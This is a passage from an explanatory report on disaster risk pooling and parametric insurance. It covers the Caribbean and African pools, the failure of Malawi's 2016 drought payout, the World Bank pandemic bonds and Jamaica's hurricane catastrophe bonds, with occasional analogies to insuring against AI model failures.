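| Caribbean pool (CCRIF) | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
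| Pacific pool | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 |

CCRIF's main weakness is Jamaica, the member with the largest modelled losses. The pool's worst years are nearly always terrible for Jamaica too, and Jamaica's average loss in those years is 94% of its average loss in its own worst years. Adding other countries from Latin America and the Caribbean would reduce this share to 60%. Adding countries such as Malaysia, Viet Nam and Bangladesh would reduce it further, because cyclones there are almost independent of Atlantic hurricanes. More members do not always help, though. The algorithm that chose the best regional pool left out Sint Maarten and Saint Martin, which share one island, because the correlation between their extreme losses is 0.95.

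The score of 0.48 looks much worse than the World Bank's estimate that pooling saved 78% of the capital for hurricanes, but I think the two studies measured different things. The World Bank looked at CCRIF's insurance policies, which capped each government's cover at $50 million per hazard. Ciullo and colleagues looked at the countries' whole losses, where Jamaica's losses weigh far more. If that accounts for most of the gap, a cap on what each member can claim protects the insurer from one huge claim and also stops the largest member from dominating the pool.

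The study covers only cyclones and doesn't estimate premiums. CCRIF also insures against earthquakes and heavy rain, which should spread its risk further. Holding less capital should make cover cheaper, but a worldwide pool would also need governments that have never worked together to agree on models and prices. Two pools may also seek the same country as a member, and someone would have to decide which one it joins.

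Cuppari and colleagues estimate costs for a hypothetical pool of parametric contracts that would pay governments when drought cuts the output of their hydroelectric dams. Of the 56 countries they considered, they kept the 15 where satellite data tracked output well enough. They estimate that pooling the contracts would cost 54% less on average than having each country hold its own reserves. Pooling would cut the part of Latvia's premium above its expected payout by 94%, but Norway's by only 11%. Latvia's claims are so small that they hardly affect the pool's worst years, while Norway's are the largest in the group. A large member may therefore have little financial reason to join, even though the pool depends on its membership.

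### When pooling saves little or nothing

A rare shared event can cancel the savings from pooling. Suppose that each of the ten members still has a 5% chance of a loss each year, but that in one year in 100 a single event hits all of them. In other years their losses are independent. The correlation between any two members is only about 0.2, but the pool now needs the full 1,000 to survive all but the worst year in 200, because the shared event happens more often than once in 200 years. The premium goes back to 11.2. For firms that all rely on the same AI model, a faulty update could be such an event.

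Recruiting more members would not solve this. Jaffee's *Commentary*, a 2006 reply to the insurance economist David Cummins, explains that when risks are independent, the capital needed per policy shrinks towards zero as the number of policies grows. When risks are correlated, some capital per policy is always necessary, however many policies there are. In the example, a pool of twenty members facing the same shared event would need 2,000.

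Very heavy tails cause a different problem, even when losses are independent. A distribution has a heavy tail if enormous losses are rare but still too likely to ignore. Suppose a loss ten times as large is always ten times as rare, and ten members split every loss equally. For each member's share to reach 100, somebody must lose 1,000. Any one member is a tenth as likely to lose 1,000 as to lose 100, but it could happen to any of the ten. These two effects cancel, so each member needs roughly as much capital as it would alone.

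If a loss ten times as large were a hundred times as rare, each member would need only about a third as much. If it were only five times as rare, joining the pool would leave every member worse off. Jaffee likewise argues that an insurer may end up more exposed after swapping half of one catastrophic risk for half of another.

In *Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets*, Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden model a market in which losses have heavy tails and insurers have limited liability, so their owners cannot lose more than they invested. Insurers in this market may decline to sell catastrophe cover or take part in reinsurance, even when the market as a whole has enough capital to share the risk fully. Taking on a few such risks can leave an insurer worse off than taking none, and sharing them is worthwhile only if enough insurers join in, so no insurer wants to go first.

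Parametric cover avoids part of this problem because it pays a fixed sum, which limits the largest claims. CCRIF will sell a government at most $150 million of cover per hazard. With the largest claims capped and enough members, pooling starts to save capital again, but a cap doesn't stop one shock from hitting many members at once.

Jaffee also doubts that heavy tails fully explain missing markets. Around 1990 the United States had active private markets for hurricane, earthquake and terrorism cover. An insurance company's shareholders can hold many other investments, so in theory they could bear a catastrophe that would ruin the company. He suspects that managers avoid these risks partly because they would lose their jobs after a disaster. He does not think a short record rules out insurance, since insurers covered telecommunications satellites from the first launch. That is encouraging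 for AI, although one satellite's failure does not usually cause others to fail.

Later work by the same economists, Ibragimov, Walden and Jaffee, suggests that the kind of company insuring a catastrophe matters too. *Equilibrium with Monoline and Multiline Structures* concludes that companies selling only one kind of cover will serve markets where the risks are few, unequal or correlated, while companies selling many kinds will serve markets with a large number of nearly independent risks. CCRIF's separate portfolios illustrate one reason. Central American governments would not want a Caribbean hurricane to use up the capital behind their own policies. An insurer with a healthy business in cars and houses might likewise want to keep AI losses away from the capital behind those policies.

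A central body might get around the 2009 trap by bringing in enough participants at once. The World Bank did something close to this in the Caribbean. It spent two years on the models and the legal structure before any government paid a premium, and then sixteen governments started on the same day.

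## The African drought pool and the problem of basis risk, from 2012

Five years after the Caribbean pool opened, the African Union set up a similar scheme for drought. African Risk Capacity (ARC) consists of an African Union agency, founded in 2012, that helps governments plan for disasters, and an insurance company that sells them parametric cover. Britain and Germany provided the company's capital as a twenty-year interest-free loan. Kenya, Mauritania, Niger and Senegal bought the first policies, for the 2014/15 season. All but Kenya received payouts, totalling $26 million against $8 million in premiums, according to *The wrong model for resilience* (Reeves 2017), a critical report for the charity ActionAid.

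Drought is harder than wind to insure in this way. A hurricane does its damage quickly, and insurers can estimate repair costs directly from wind speed with a damage curve. A lack of rain causes hunger months later, and how much hunger depends on what farmers planted, what food costs, and what families have left from the previous year.

### From rainfall to a payout

ARC's model, Africa RiskView, compares satellite estimates of rainfall with the water that a reference crop needs over its growing period. Where the crop had too little water, the model uses fixed data on the local population's vulnerability to estimate how many people were affected. It then converts that number into the cost of helping them, called the response cost. The policy pays if the response cost at the end of the season is above an agreed threshold. Each government works with ARC beforehand to customise the model, which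 includes choosing the reference crop.

Malawi paid $4.7 million for its 2015/16 policy. If the modelled response cost exceeded $58.58 million, equivalent to 1.39 million people affected at about $42 each, Malawi would receive a share of the excess, up to $30 million. If its share were 30%, a drought that affected 2 million people would have a response cost of about $84 million, and Malawi would receive just under $8 million of the $26 million excess.

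The Caribbean pool lets governments spend payouts largely as they wish. ARC requires a contingency plan before it sells a policy. After a drought, the government must also submit a final spending plan, which ARC has to approve before it pays.

### Malawi's missing drought

Malawi had tried this kind of protection before. For four years, with support from Britain and the World Bank, the government held derivative contracts that would pay if a national average drought index fell below a threshold. They never paid, despite droughts, because whenever one part of the country was dry, enough rain fell elsewhere to keep the average above the threshold.

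Floods and drought damaged Malawi's 2015 harvest and left the national grain reserve almost empty. A record El Niño then brought a severe drought, and in April 2016 the president declared a state of emergency. In May a government committee, working with UN agencies and charities, estimated that 6.5 million of the country's 17 million people would need food aid over the following year. By July the government had a $395 million response plan but was $304 million short of funding it.

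Africa RiskView estimated that 20,594 people were affected, all in two districts in the centre of the country, although field surveys found that the south was worst hit. The estimate was far below 1.39 million, so ARC owed nothing.

African Risk Capacity (2016) reported from its investigation that the model had worked as designed and that the satellite rainfall data agreed with Malawi's own rain gauges. ARC then surveyed households with researchers from a university in Lilongwe. The customised model assumed that farmers grew maize that ripens in 120 to 140 days, but many had switched to varieties that ripen in 90. Reeves puts the share of quick-ripening maize at 60%. Its short season left no time for later rain to make up for a dry spell at the wrong moment. When ARC changed only the reference crop, the estimate rose to about 2 million people, according to Malawian officials at a climate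 conference that November (The Nation, *Malawi to receive K6bn drought insurance payout*).

ARC approved a payout to Malawi at a meeting in Washington on 8 October 2016 and announced the sum, $8.1 million, on 14 November. Malawi's plan had assumed a payout in May 2016, so that food distribution could begin by August. The money arrived in January 2017, eight months late, and covered about 2% of the cost of the response.

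ARC made the payment by issuing an amended policy after the season was over. A senior official told Reeves that ARC's staff had refused to review the original decision and that the government had to take its case to the board. In September a newspaper quoted the finance minister as saying the two sides had agreed on $4 million, which suggests bargaining. ARC denied that it had negotiated but confirmed that it had no set procedure for reviewing a payout decision. Reeves opposes this kind of drought insurance altogether, so his judgements should be read with some caution, but ARC's own account supports him on the maize.

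The reinsurers had agreed to cover the original policy, with its original assumption about maize, so they did not contribute. Kramer, Rusconi and Glauber note in *Five Years of Regional Risk Pooling* (2020) that ARC drew on its capital reserve for payments of this kind. Malawi did not renew its policy for the next season but later rejoined, and in August 2024 it received $11.2 million after another El Niño drought (ABC News, *Malawi receives an insurance payout of $11.2 million for El Nino-linked drought*).

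### Four sources of basis risk

Malawi's payout failed because the model's assumptions about what was exposed to the drought were wrong. The rainfall figures were sound, and the calculation worked as designed. Such errors are hard to spot because a model can match every past drought and still be out of date. ARC's interim analysis suggested that the team had focused on fitting the model to past droughts and paid too little attention to what farmers were currently planting. An insurer covering businesses against the failure of an AI model would need to know which of them relied on that model and for what, and that information could go out of date within months.

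The simplest fault is a wrong measurement. In 2021 poor rainfall data led to large gaps between ARC's modelled losses and conditions on the ground in several countries, according to *Value for money in sovereign drought insurance*, a briefing by Oxford Policy Management, the consultancy that evaluates ARC for the British government. An insurer can reduce this risk by checking one source of data against another.

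Even if the measurements and the exposure data are right, the model may misjudge how one leads to the other. Reeves points out that Africa RiskView ignored when in its growth a crop ran short of water and how heat affected its water needs. It also ignored the previous year's bad harvest and food prices, although maize in Malawi cost over 60% more in May 2016 than its three-year average for that month. These gaps probably help explain why the corrected estimate of 2 million was still less than a third of the official figure. The two numbers also measure different things, since the government's committee counted everyone who would go short of food, whatever the reason.

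Finally, the policy may not cover the peril that causes the loss, as Saint Lucia's did not cover heavy rain in 2010. ARC at first covered only drought, so a government whose farmers lost their crops to a flood had no claim.

Martinez-Diaz, Sidner and McClamrock (2019), in *The Future of Disaster Risk Pooling for Developing Countries*, distinguish technical basis risk from unmet expectations, where the model works properly but the government expected a payout it did not receive. This can happen when a storm falls just short of the attachment point. The distinction may not matter to a finance minister who has to explain to parliament why the country paid a premium and received nothing, and either problem can lead a government to drop its cover.

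Nobody knows how much basis risk ARC's policies carry overall. Kramer and colleagues compared the response costs the model estimated with the actual costs of past droughts. The two correlated reasonably well in Burkina Faso, Senegal, Zimbabwe and Kenya's rangelands. In many other countries the correlation was low or there was too little data to tell; Ghana, for example, had a record of actual costs for only one year.

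### When refusing cover is rational

Basis risk changes who should want insurance. In *A Theory of Rational Demand for Index Insurance*, the economist Daniel Clarke (2011) explains why, using the case of index insurance, another name for parametric cover, sold to poor farmers. In trials in two Indian states, only 5–10% of households bought rainfall cover, although most households named rainfall as their biggest risk. The most cautious households were especially unlikely to buy. Clarke argues that the farmers may have been right not to buy, whereas other economists blamed distrust, a shortage of cash or poor understanding of the product.

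Suppose a farmer has a 10% chance each year of losing 100. An index also triggers in 10% of years, but it misses three of every ten losses and triggers without a loss in 3% of years. Full cover pays 100 whenever the index triggers and costs 15 a year, which is 1.5 times the expected payout.

| | Chance each year | Result without cover | Result with cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loss, no payout | 87% | 0 | −15 |
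| Loss and payout | 7% | −100 | −15 |
| Loss, no payout | 3% | −100 | −115 |
| Payout, no loss | 3% | 0 | +85 |

Without cover, the farmer's worst possible loss is 100. With cover, it is 115, because the farmer can lose both the crop and the premium without receiving a payout. Buying half as much cover only reduces this to 107.5. Someone who cares above all about the worst case should therefore buy none. Indemnity insurance at the same price would leave the farmer 15 down every year, so the same person should buy as much of it as possible.

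Someone who doesn't mind risk should also refuse, since the cover costs 15 and pays back 10 on average. Under one standard mathematical model of risk aversion that Clarke uses, demand for this policy rises with caution and then falls. Caution can be measured as the most a person would pay to avoid a coin toss that might cost them 100. Someone who would pay 56 should buy no cover, someone who would pay 79 should cover 57% of the loss, and someone who would pay 93 should cover only 26%.

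Using data on maize yields and weather-based payouts in a developing country, Clarke calculated that no risk-averse farmer should buy the cover if it cost more than 1.75 times the expected payout. Other researchers had calculated this multiple for some unsubsidised Indian policies, and it was at least 1.75 for all of them.

A government is in a stronger position than a farmer because it can often borrow or appeal to donors, and the premium is a small part of its budget. Even so, for most of 2016 Malawi was in the situation shown in the third row of the table, with a disaster to pay for and $4.7 million less to spend on it.

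### Was the African pool worth its cost?

Clarke also helped to write the economic case for ARC. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the African Risk Capacity Facility* (Clarke and Hill, 2012), written for the World Food Programme and the African Union, estimated that the pool could bring poor households up to $1.90 in extra benefits for every dollar spent, compared with ordinary emergency aid. Most of the estimated gain came from faster help, which can spare families from having to sell their livestock after a failed harvest. According to a summary of the study in African Risk Capacity's *Food Security & Risk Management*, the pool would offer no economic gain without a contingency plan to deliver the money quickly.

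Kramer and colleagues later updated the calculation, in work that the World Food Programme funded on ARC's behalf. If donors spent $1 million on ordinary aid, it would reach 1,075 poor households with $400 each, a benefit of $430,000, seven to nine months after the harvest. If they spent it on premiums priced at 1.35 times the expected payout, governments would receive about $741,000 in payouts on average. Because it is better targeted, this smaller sum would still reach 1,042 poor households. It would also arrive four or five months after the harvest, which would save each household a further $1,245 in losses. The total benefit would be $1.71 million, or $1.28 more per dollar spent than ordinary aid.

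If the food takes six or seven months to arrive, the $1,245 disappears, and households do slightly worse than under ordinary aid. Their calculation gives $1.90 again only if the government delivers aid through a standing scheme that expands automatically in a drought, but most ARC members planned to hand out food. Kramer and colleagues also suggest that families who know they are covered will invest more in their farms, which would raise the gain to $3 or more per dollar. But the villagers Reeves interviewed in Malawi had never heard of ARC.

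The case for the pool therefore depends on whether aid arrives earlier. Ward, Hrdlickova and colleagues (2024), in *Independent Evaluation of the African Risk Capacity*, checked this for 19 payouts to 11 countries between 2020 and 2023. They reviewed documents for all the countries and held interviews and village discussions in Madagascar, Malawi and Mauritania. For the 16 drought payouts, the median time from the end of the season to ARC's payment was 116 days. Excluding countries where the model's estimates did not match losses on the ground, the median was 68 days. The evaluators traced the longest delays to these mismatches and to the approval of governments' final plans.

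Only one of the five responses the evaluators studied closely reached people faster than aid usually did in a similar crisis. In three of the four for which they had evidence from villagers, families were already selling animals or household goods when the help came. The exception was in Mauritania, where a policy held by an aid organisation rather than the government paid for help just before families reached that point. Five cases are a small sample, and the villagers the evaluators heard from said the aid met urgent needs. But if most payouts arrive no faster than ordinary aid, then by the arithmetic above most of the expected benefit is missing.

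In the earlier briefing, Oxford Policy Management had rated the payouts "good" for reliability and timeliness because three out of four met ARC's 30-day target. The 30 days start when a policy triggers, so they leave out any months that a government spends arguing that the policy should have triggered.

The pool has also cost more than its designers expected. Clarke and Hill assumed that running costs would take 5% of premiums and reinsurance 15%. In 2021 running costs took 14%, and ARC was paying reinsurers the equivalent of 81% of its expected payouts. Kramer and colleagues suspect that donors preferred heavy reinsurance because it protected their loan. As a result, members paid high premiums and the pool's capital grew little.

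For *Independent Evaluation of the African Risk Capacity* (2022), an earlier stage of the same evaluation, Hillier, Ward and colleagues interviewed 64 people and found that governments valued the help with planning more than they trusted the drought model. By 2021, only 16 of the 36 member states had ever bought drought cover, even though donors were subsidising premiums. Donors had provided about $250 million in total by January 2022, including the company's capital. Hillier and colleagues called for an outside review of the model, and Ward and colleagues repeated the request two years later.

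### Paying for the misses

A pool can improve its model. In 2019 the Caribbean pool replaced the hurricane and earthquake model it had used since 2011, and added soil saturation and short bursts of intense rain to its rainfall model, according to Intelligent Insurer's *CCRIF expands cover and introduces new risk model for tropical cyclones* (2019). A better model costs money to build but doesn't slow payouts, provided that everyone agrees on it before the season starts. Kramer and colleagues suggest also adjusting the model during the season, for example when late rains delay planting. The reinsurers would have to accept each adjustment, or the pool would have to pay the difference itself, as ARC did in Malawi.

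The Caribbean pool's aggregate deductible cover, first offered in 2017, deals with near misses. It can provide a minimum payment when a storm or earthquake causes a modelled loss below the attachment point. Because the rule is in the contract, the payment can be quick and nobody has to lobby for it. But the cover makes the pool pay out more often, and in 2019/20 the pool had to absorb the extra cost because members got the feature at no extra charge. It is better suited to unmet expectations than to a case like Malawi's, where the model detected almost no drought.

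A discretionary top-up can correct any kind of miss, and ARC's payment to Malawi was effectively one. The payment took months, drew on the pool's capital reserve, and gave other members reason to think payouts were negotiable. Reeves reports that the German government, one of ARC's two lenders, insisted publicly that the payment should set no precedent. Reeves would prefer a fund set aside for misses, with a fixed review procedure. Martinez-Diaz and colleagues also want rules that members can read in advance. ARC has since adopted principles for handling basis risk, but in 2024 Ward and colleagues were still asking it for a faster, standard process.

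Another approach is to change the trigger. A double trigger pays only if the index passes its threshold and the policyholder also proves a loss. Requiring proof helps keep regulators from treating the contract as a derivative, and Clarke notes that international accounting standards make the same distinction. It also prevents payouts to people who lost nothing, which makes the cover cheaper. But proving a loss takes time, and the requirement doesn't help a buyer whose loss the index missed. To cover that buyer, the contract has to pay when either of two indexes triggers.

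The comparison of the three designs for the farmer in Clarke's model assumes that each policy costs 1.5 times its expected payout, and that the two indexes are equally accurate and have independent errors.

| Trigger | Chance of a loss with no payout | Chance of a payout with no loss | Premium | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One index | 3% | 3% | 15 | −115 |
| One index plus proof of loss | 3% | none | 10.5 | −110.5 |
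| Either of two indexes | 0.9% | 5.9% | 22.5 | −122.5 |

Requiring proof of loss cuts the premium by 30% but leaves the farmer just as likely to go unpaid after a loss. The second index makes an unpaid loss less than a third as likely, but it raises the premium by half and makes the worst outcome worse. It helps only if it fails for different reasons from the first. A second satellite reading of Malawi's rainfall would have matched the first, and neither would have detected the change in the maize.

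## The pandemic bond, 2017 to 2020

Delay makes an epidemic more expensive to stop. The World Health Organization (WHO) put the cost of an effective response to Ebola in West Africa in 2014 at $5 million in the first month, $71 million three months later and $490 million a month after that, according to a 2020 article by Ritchie and Plant for the Center for Global Development, a think tank. Donors were slow to act while the sum was still small. In 2016 the World Bank set up the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility (PEF) to have money ready for the next outbreak, and in June 2017 it sold the first pandemic bonds.

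### Who put up the money

The facility covered the 76 or so countries that can borrow from the International Development Association (IDA), the World Bank's arm for its poorest members. Japan and Germany funded the premiums (World Bank 2017), so these countries paid nothing for the cover. Investors bought $320 million of three-year bonds, and other companies took on $105 million of the same risk through catastrophe swaps, so the facility could receive at most $425 million. Alongside this "insurance window", the facility had a smaller "cash window", a donor fund that a steering committee could spend at its discretion on outbreaks the insurance did not cover.

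The bonds and swaps came in two classes. The modelled risks below are from *IBRD CAR 111-112*, the deal's entry in Artemis' trade directory of catastrophe bonds.

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Diseases | New influenza viruses, coronaviruses | Ebola and Marburg, coronaviruses, Lassa, Rift Valley and Crimean-Congo fevers |
| Bonds | $225 million | $95 million |
| Swaps | $50 million | $55 million |
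| Yearly interest above a benchmark rate | 6.5% | 11.1% |
| Modelled chance of a payout in any year | 4.9% | 9.4% |
| Expected loss | 3.6% | 7.7% |
| Most that a coronavirus could release | 16.67% | 100% |

If the swaps carried the same expected loss as the bonds, the facility would receive about $21 million in an average year. Ritchie and Plant put the premiums at around $36 million a year, which gives a pricing multiple of about 1.7. That is close to what the Caribbean pool paid for its first reinsurance, and low for a risk that nobody had sold to investors before. Demand exceeded the amount on offer by 200%, and the Bank was able to cut the interest rate it had first proposed.

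### From outbreak to payout

The Bank chose the conditions with WHO, using historical data on each disease. For a coronavirus, Class B required at least 250 deaths in countries that borrow from the Bank, at least 250 cases on a rolling count, and laboratory confirmation of more than 20% of all cases, according to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020). Class A required more than 2,500 deaths, according to Next Finance, a trade site. For Ebola, Class B paid out in steps as deaths rose, starting with 30% of the class, or $45 million, at 250 deaths.

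The disease also had to cross a border, with at least 20 deaths in each of two countries.

Then the number of cases in the Bank's borrowing countries had to be growing exponentially. AIR Worldwide, which had modelled the risk for investors, calculated the growth for each week from WHO's figures for that week and the next, and reported the result three days after the second week ended.

None of this counted until at least 12 weeks after the outbreak began. The growth test also needed two weeks of data and the report took three days, so the earliest possible payout came more than 14 weeks after the start. In 2014 the cost of fighting Ebola grew about a hundredfold in roughly that time.

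In *The future of pandemic financing*, a series of articles from the Centre for Disaster Protection, Conor Meenan suggests some reasons the bond was so hard to trigger. Early case counts fluctuate, so Meenan thinks the designers may have wanted 12 weeks of data before trusting a trend. The growth test would show that an outbreak was still getting worse when the money arrived. Each extra condition also made a payout less likely, which lowered the premium. The payouts were meant to be rare, and only two outbreaks since 2006 would have met the criteria, according to *Consider inequality*, a commentary from early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

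### Ebola in Congo

An Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 first tested the conditions. By December there were more than 250 confirmed deaths, enough for the first $45 million if the other conditions held. In June 2019 a Congolese family crossed into Uganda to seek treatment, and four people died there. By then the outbreak had killed almost 1,400 people, enough to release 60% of Class B, or $90 million, but the payout also required 16 more deaths in Uganda. The insurance window never paid, though the cash window gave $50 million. BusinessLIVE's *Complex triggering mechanism of 'Ebola bonds' slows ability to stem outbreak* (2019) reported that by August the death toll was more than 1,800 and the bondholders were still collecting interest.

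Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan (2025) argue in *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response* that the trigger worked as intended in this case. In their view, critics should have objected to the donors' decision to buy cover for epidemics that spread across several countries, not to the trigger's arithmetic. This is a fair reading of the contract, but it makes the decision look worse, because Congo had one of the deadliest Ebola outbreaks on record and its chance of being paid depended on how many people died in Uganda. Ritchie and Plant add that deaths may have been undercounted, since poor countries often struggle to track cases.

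### COVID-19

Both classes covered coronaviruses, and the pandemic eventually met every condition. Time under the contract was counted from 31 December 2019, when China told WHO about the outbreak.

| Date | Days since the start | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February 2020 | 58 | Iran reports 26 deaths, the first country outside China to pass 20 |
| 2 March | 62 | Traders offer as little as 5 cents on the dollar for Class B bonds |
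| 24 March | 84 | The 12 weeks end |
| 9 April | 100 | AIR's first report finds no exponential growth |
| 16 April | 107 | AIR's second report finds growth from 31 March, and the bonds trigger |
| 27 April | 118 | The steering committee divides the money among 64 countries |
| 30 September | 274 | The last of the money reaches the countries |

By about the end of February, enough people had died in enough countries to meet the bond's thresholds for deaths and geographic spread. The waiting period and the growth test took another seven weeks. The price of the Class B bonds shows that investors had concluded they would lose their money more than six weeks before the payout conditions were confirmed.

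Artemis suggests that the growth test failed at first because it included cases from China, a Bank borrower, where they were falling steeply while the virus took hold elsewhere. Malawi's drought contracts had a similar flaw, because rain in one part of the country hid drought in another. Euromoney's *Pandemic bond trigger failure shows flaws of relying on reporting* blamed the bonds' dependence on poor countries' ability to report cases. Both explanations are plausible, and the two problems would have reinforced each other. Meenan notes that with slightly different case numbers the bonds might easily have paid nothing.

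Class B paid its full $150 million. Class A paid 16.67%, or $45.84 million, for a total of $195.84 million. The other $229 million was available only for influenza, and investors kept it. Each of the 64 countries received between $1 million and $15 million, an average of about $3 million.

### Too slow, too complex, too good for investors?

The facility's brochure had promised that the insurance would pay "within days of an outbreak". Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, said the scheme "waits for people to die", and Lawrence Summers, once the Bank's chief economist, called it "an embarrassing mistake". *The devil's in the detail* (Tacheva, Brown and colleagues, 2025), a review of new ways to pay for pandemic response, quotes both and largely agrees with them.

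The Bank defended the bonds' speed by saying that the money came early for the countries it was meant to help. When the bonds triggered, IDA countries had reported only 4,653 cases, or 0.62% of the world's total. Meenan replies that those cases came from 59 countries, so there were signs of a serious crisis much earlier. The Bank's figure also depends on testing, since countries that tested few people would have reported few cases. Ritchie and Plant offer a better defence, that the Bank had already committed billions of dollars to poor countries, so the delay mostly postponed its own reimbursement. But if the Bank could find the money without the bonds, its need for them is less clear.

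The complexity is harder to defend. The contract documents were public, and Zoë Scott, writing in the same series as Meenan, calls the facility more transparent than most disaster-finance schemes, but she also calls the documents extremely complicated. Madhav and colleagues note that outsiders could not quickly repeat the growth calculation, because the method and data were hard to obtain. A government with cover from the Caribbean pool can choose its own attachment point, whereas IDA governments had two non-voting seats on the facility's steering committee. It is unclear how far the Bank consulted the other IDA governments when it designed the scheme.

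Critics also said the scheme rewarded investors. Brim and Wenham argued this in the British Medical Journal in October 2019, when the insurance window had paid nothing, according to LSE's *World Bank pandemic financing scheme serves private sector interests*. Six months later, the insurance had paid out $195.84 million. Donors paid $107.2 million in premiums over the three years, so investors and swap sellers as a group lost about $89 million on the insurance.

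That does not make the bonds a good purchase. Ritchie and Plant compare the result to a winning lottery ticket, which was still a bad bet on average. Insurance makes sense for losses that the buyer would struggle to bear, such as Grenada's in 2004. The World Bank could easily have borne a loss of $425 million, since its lending had risen or fallen by more than that in eight of the previous nine years. It could have promised to pay poor countries from its own funds on the same trigger and avoided paying the investors' margin. The remaining argument for the bonds is that a contract with outsiders is harder to break than a promise by the Bank to itself. The sources on both sides say little about how much that is worth.

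### Why there was no second bond

The Bank had been working on an improved version, but in July 2020 a spokesperson told the Financial Times that there would be no "PEF 2.0", according to Artemis' *World Bank shelves plan for PEF 2.0 & further pandemic cat bonds*. The bonds matured that month, and the facility closed in April 2021. The Bank's fact sheet gives no reason. GlobalCapital's *World Bank pandemic bond should be the prototype, not the end* attributes the decision to the criticism. Cost may also have contributed, since Ritchie and Plant expected investors to demand higher premiums after COVID-19.

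The facility also had two conflicting purposes. The Bank wanted to get money to poor countries, but it also wanted to create a market for pandemic risk, and creating markets is part of its mandate, as Stein and Sridhar noted in 2017. The Centre for Disaster Protection's *The future of pandemic financing* notes that the scheme could have met both aims while overpaying for its insurance. Daniel Clarke, who modelled the demand for drought cover, still argued in Devex's *Now is not the time for the World Bank to step back* that the Bank should improve the scheme rather than drop it.

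The Bank now hosts the Pandemic Fund, which makes grants mainly to help countries prepare for outbreaks. The fund has adopted procedures for emergency funding (Pandemic Fund, 2025) and reports that it gave rapid support in recent Ebola and mpox outbreaks (Pandemic Fund, 2026).

### How an epidemic differs from a storm

Unlike a weather agency's wind readings, WHO's case counts come from the affected governments. Some of them cannot test many people, and Madhav and colleagues point out that laboratories are often scarcest in the countries that most need the cover. Others have reasons not to report an outbreak, since doing so can lead to trade restrictions. South Africa suffered for being the first to report the omicron variant of COVID-19.

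The prospect of a payout gives governments a reason to look harder for cases. This is good for public health but a problem for the insurer, because better testing makes a payout more likely even if the disease is no worse, and the premium does not account for that. Madhav and colleagues doubt that payouts are large enough to change much. An AI company whose own incident reports could trigger a payout would have similarly mixed motives.

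WHO supplied the figures, had a non-voting seat on the steering committee and received some of the money for its work in the affected countries. The trigger did not depend on WHO declaring an emergency, which limited its conflict of interest. In 2024 the vaccine alliance Gavi set up a $500 million fund that relies on such declarations, with a committee making the final decision. This is simpler and probably quicker, but Madhav and colleagues warn that officials may be either more or less willing to declare an emergency when money depends on it.

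An epidemic has no clear beginning, unlike a hurricane, which makes landfall at a known time. If China had told WHO about the virus later, the 12 weeks would have started later, however fast the virus was spreading. It can also be unclear whether a new variant belongs to the same event. Insurers have had long court fights over this kind of question, such as whether the two planes that hit the World Trade Center were one event or two.

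The biggest difference is that an early payment in an epidemic can reduce the loss itself. The Caribbean pool pays after the storm has passed, so a late payment delays repairs but does not make the storm worse. In an epidemic, money helps most in the first weeks, when the evidence is weakest. Madhav and colleagues imagine a policy that pays after 20 deaths from Nipah virus. In their example, 40 people catch it, 19 die within three weeks, and the last patient dies a week later, so the policy pays only once the outbreak is over.

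A payment before the disease arrives could do even more, by funding border checks and hospital supplies, but the PEF gave nothing to countries without cases. African Risk Capacity, the drought insurer, has since come closer to this with an epidemic policy for Senegal. For Ebola and Marburg, it pays on laboratory-confirmed cases, very early in an outbreak. Case counts are least certain then, so the faster payment carries a greater risk of error. Because the policy covers a single country, payment does not depend on deaths in another.

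## Jamaica's catastrophe bonds, 2021 to 2026

In July 2021, three months after the pandemic facility closed, the World Bank issued a catastrophe bond that covered Jamaica against hurricanes. It has since issued two more for Jamaica, and all three have the same kind of trigger. One of them was in force during a near miss and a later catastrophe.

Jamaica was the first small island state to sponsor a catastrophe bond of its own. It already belonged to CCRIF, the Caribbean insurance pool, but CCRIF limits how much cover each government can buy. Jamaica pays for minor disasters from reserve funds, relies on CCRIF and pre-arranged credit lines for larger ones, and uses the bonds only for the rarest and most destructive storms.

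### From storm to payout

The World Bank sells the bond to investors and signs a matching insurance contract with Jamaica. According to Artemis, Jamaica paid the 2024 bond's risk margin, the 7 percentage points of interest above the benchmark rate, and the World Bank paid the rest of the interest. The risk margin is the insurance premium, which came to $10.5 million a year for $150 million of cover.

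The contract divides the island and the sea around it into 19 boxes. Each box has a threshold for central pressure, the air pressure at a storm's centre, which falls as a hurricane strengthens. If the storm's centre enters a box with a pressure at or below the threshold, Jamaica receives at least 30% of the principal, and the share rises linearly to 100% as the pressure falls. If a box in the 2026 bond had a threshold of 950 millibars and paid in full at 900, a storm that crossed it at 925 would release 65% of the principal, or $130 million.

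After a storm, Jamaica notifies the calculation agent, an outside firm that works out the payout. AIR Worldwide was the agent for the first two Jamaican bonds, and Moody's RMS is the agent for the third. The agent takes the storm's position and pressure from the US National Hurricane Center, finds the boxes the storm crossed and applies the formula. Older bonds often relied on the Center's final storm records, which could take weeks to appear. Jamaica's bonds use the working file that the Center updates during the storm, according to Artemis' *Jamaica battered by hurricane Beryl, but IBRD catastrophe bond appears safe*.

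AIR also built the risk model behind the first two bonds. Its two roles would be worrying if it had any discretion over the payout as agent, but anyone with the map and the public storm data can repeat the calculation. Outsiders couldn't easily repeat the growth test used for the pandemic bonds.

### Beryl misses by 15 kilometres

The first bond paid nothing because no hurricane crossed Jamaica during the bond's three seasons. The second took effect in May 2024, and Hurricane Beryl arrived two months later. Its centre passed just south of the island with a pressure of about 959 millibars. The bond paid nothing because the two boxes Beryl crossed had lower thresholds, of 950 and 940 millibars. A neighbouring box had a threshold of 960 millibars. Meenan estimates in *Hurricane Beryl* that Jamaica would have received at least $45 million if the storm had passed 15 kilometres further north or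 its pressure had been 10 millibars lower.

The result angered critics, partly because catastrophe bonds were then earning investors double-digit returns, as Fortune's *Hurricane Beryl didn’t trigger a catastrophe bond* (2024) reported. Ahmed and Rambarran (2024), in *World Bank Should Course-Correct for More Flexible CAT Bond Trigger Conditions*, pointed out that Jamaica was due to pay $42 million in premiums over four years. They wanted the Bank to combine the pressure thresholds with softer conditions, such as a declared state of emergency, as its disaster credit line already does. But bond investors, unlike the lender of a credit line, are not repaid after a payout, so they would probably charge much more if the government could trigger one by declaring an emergency.

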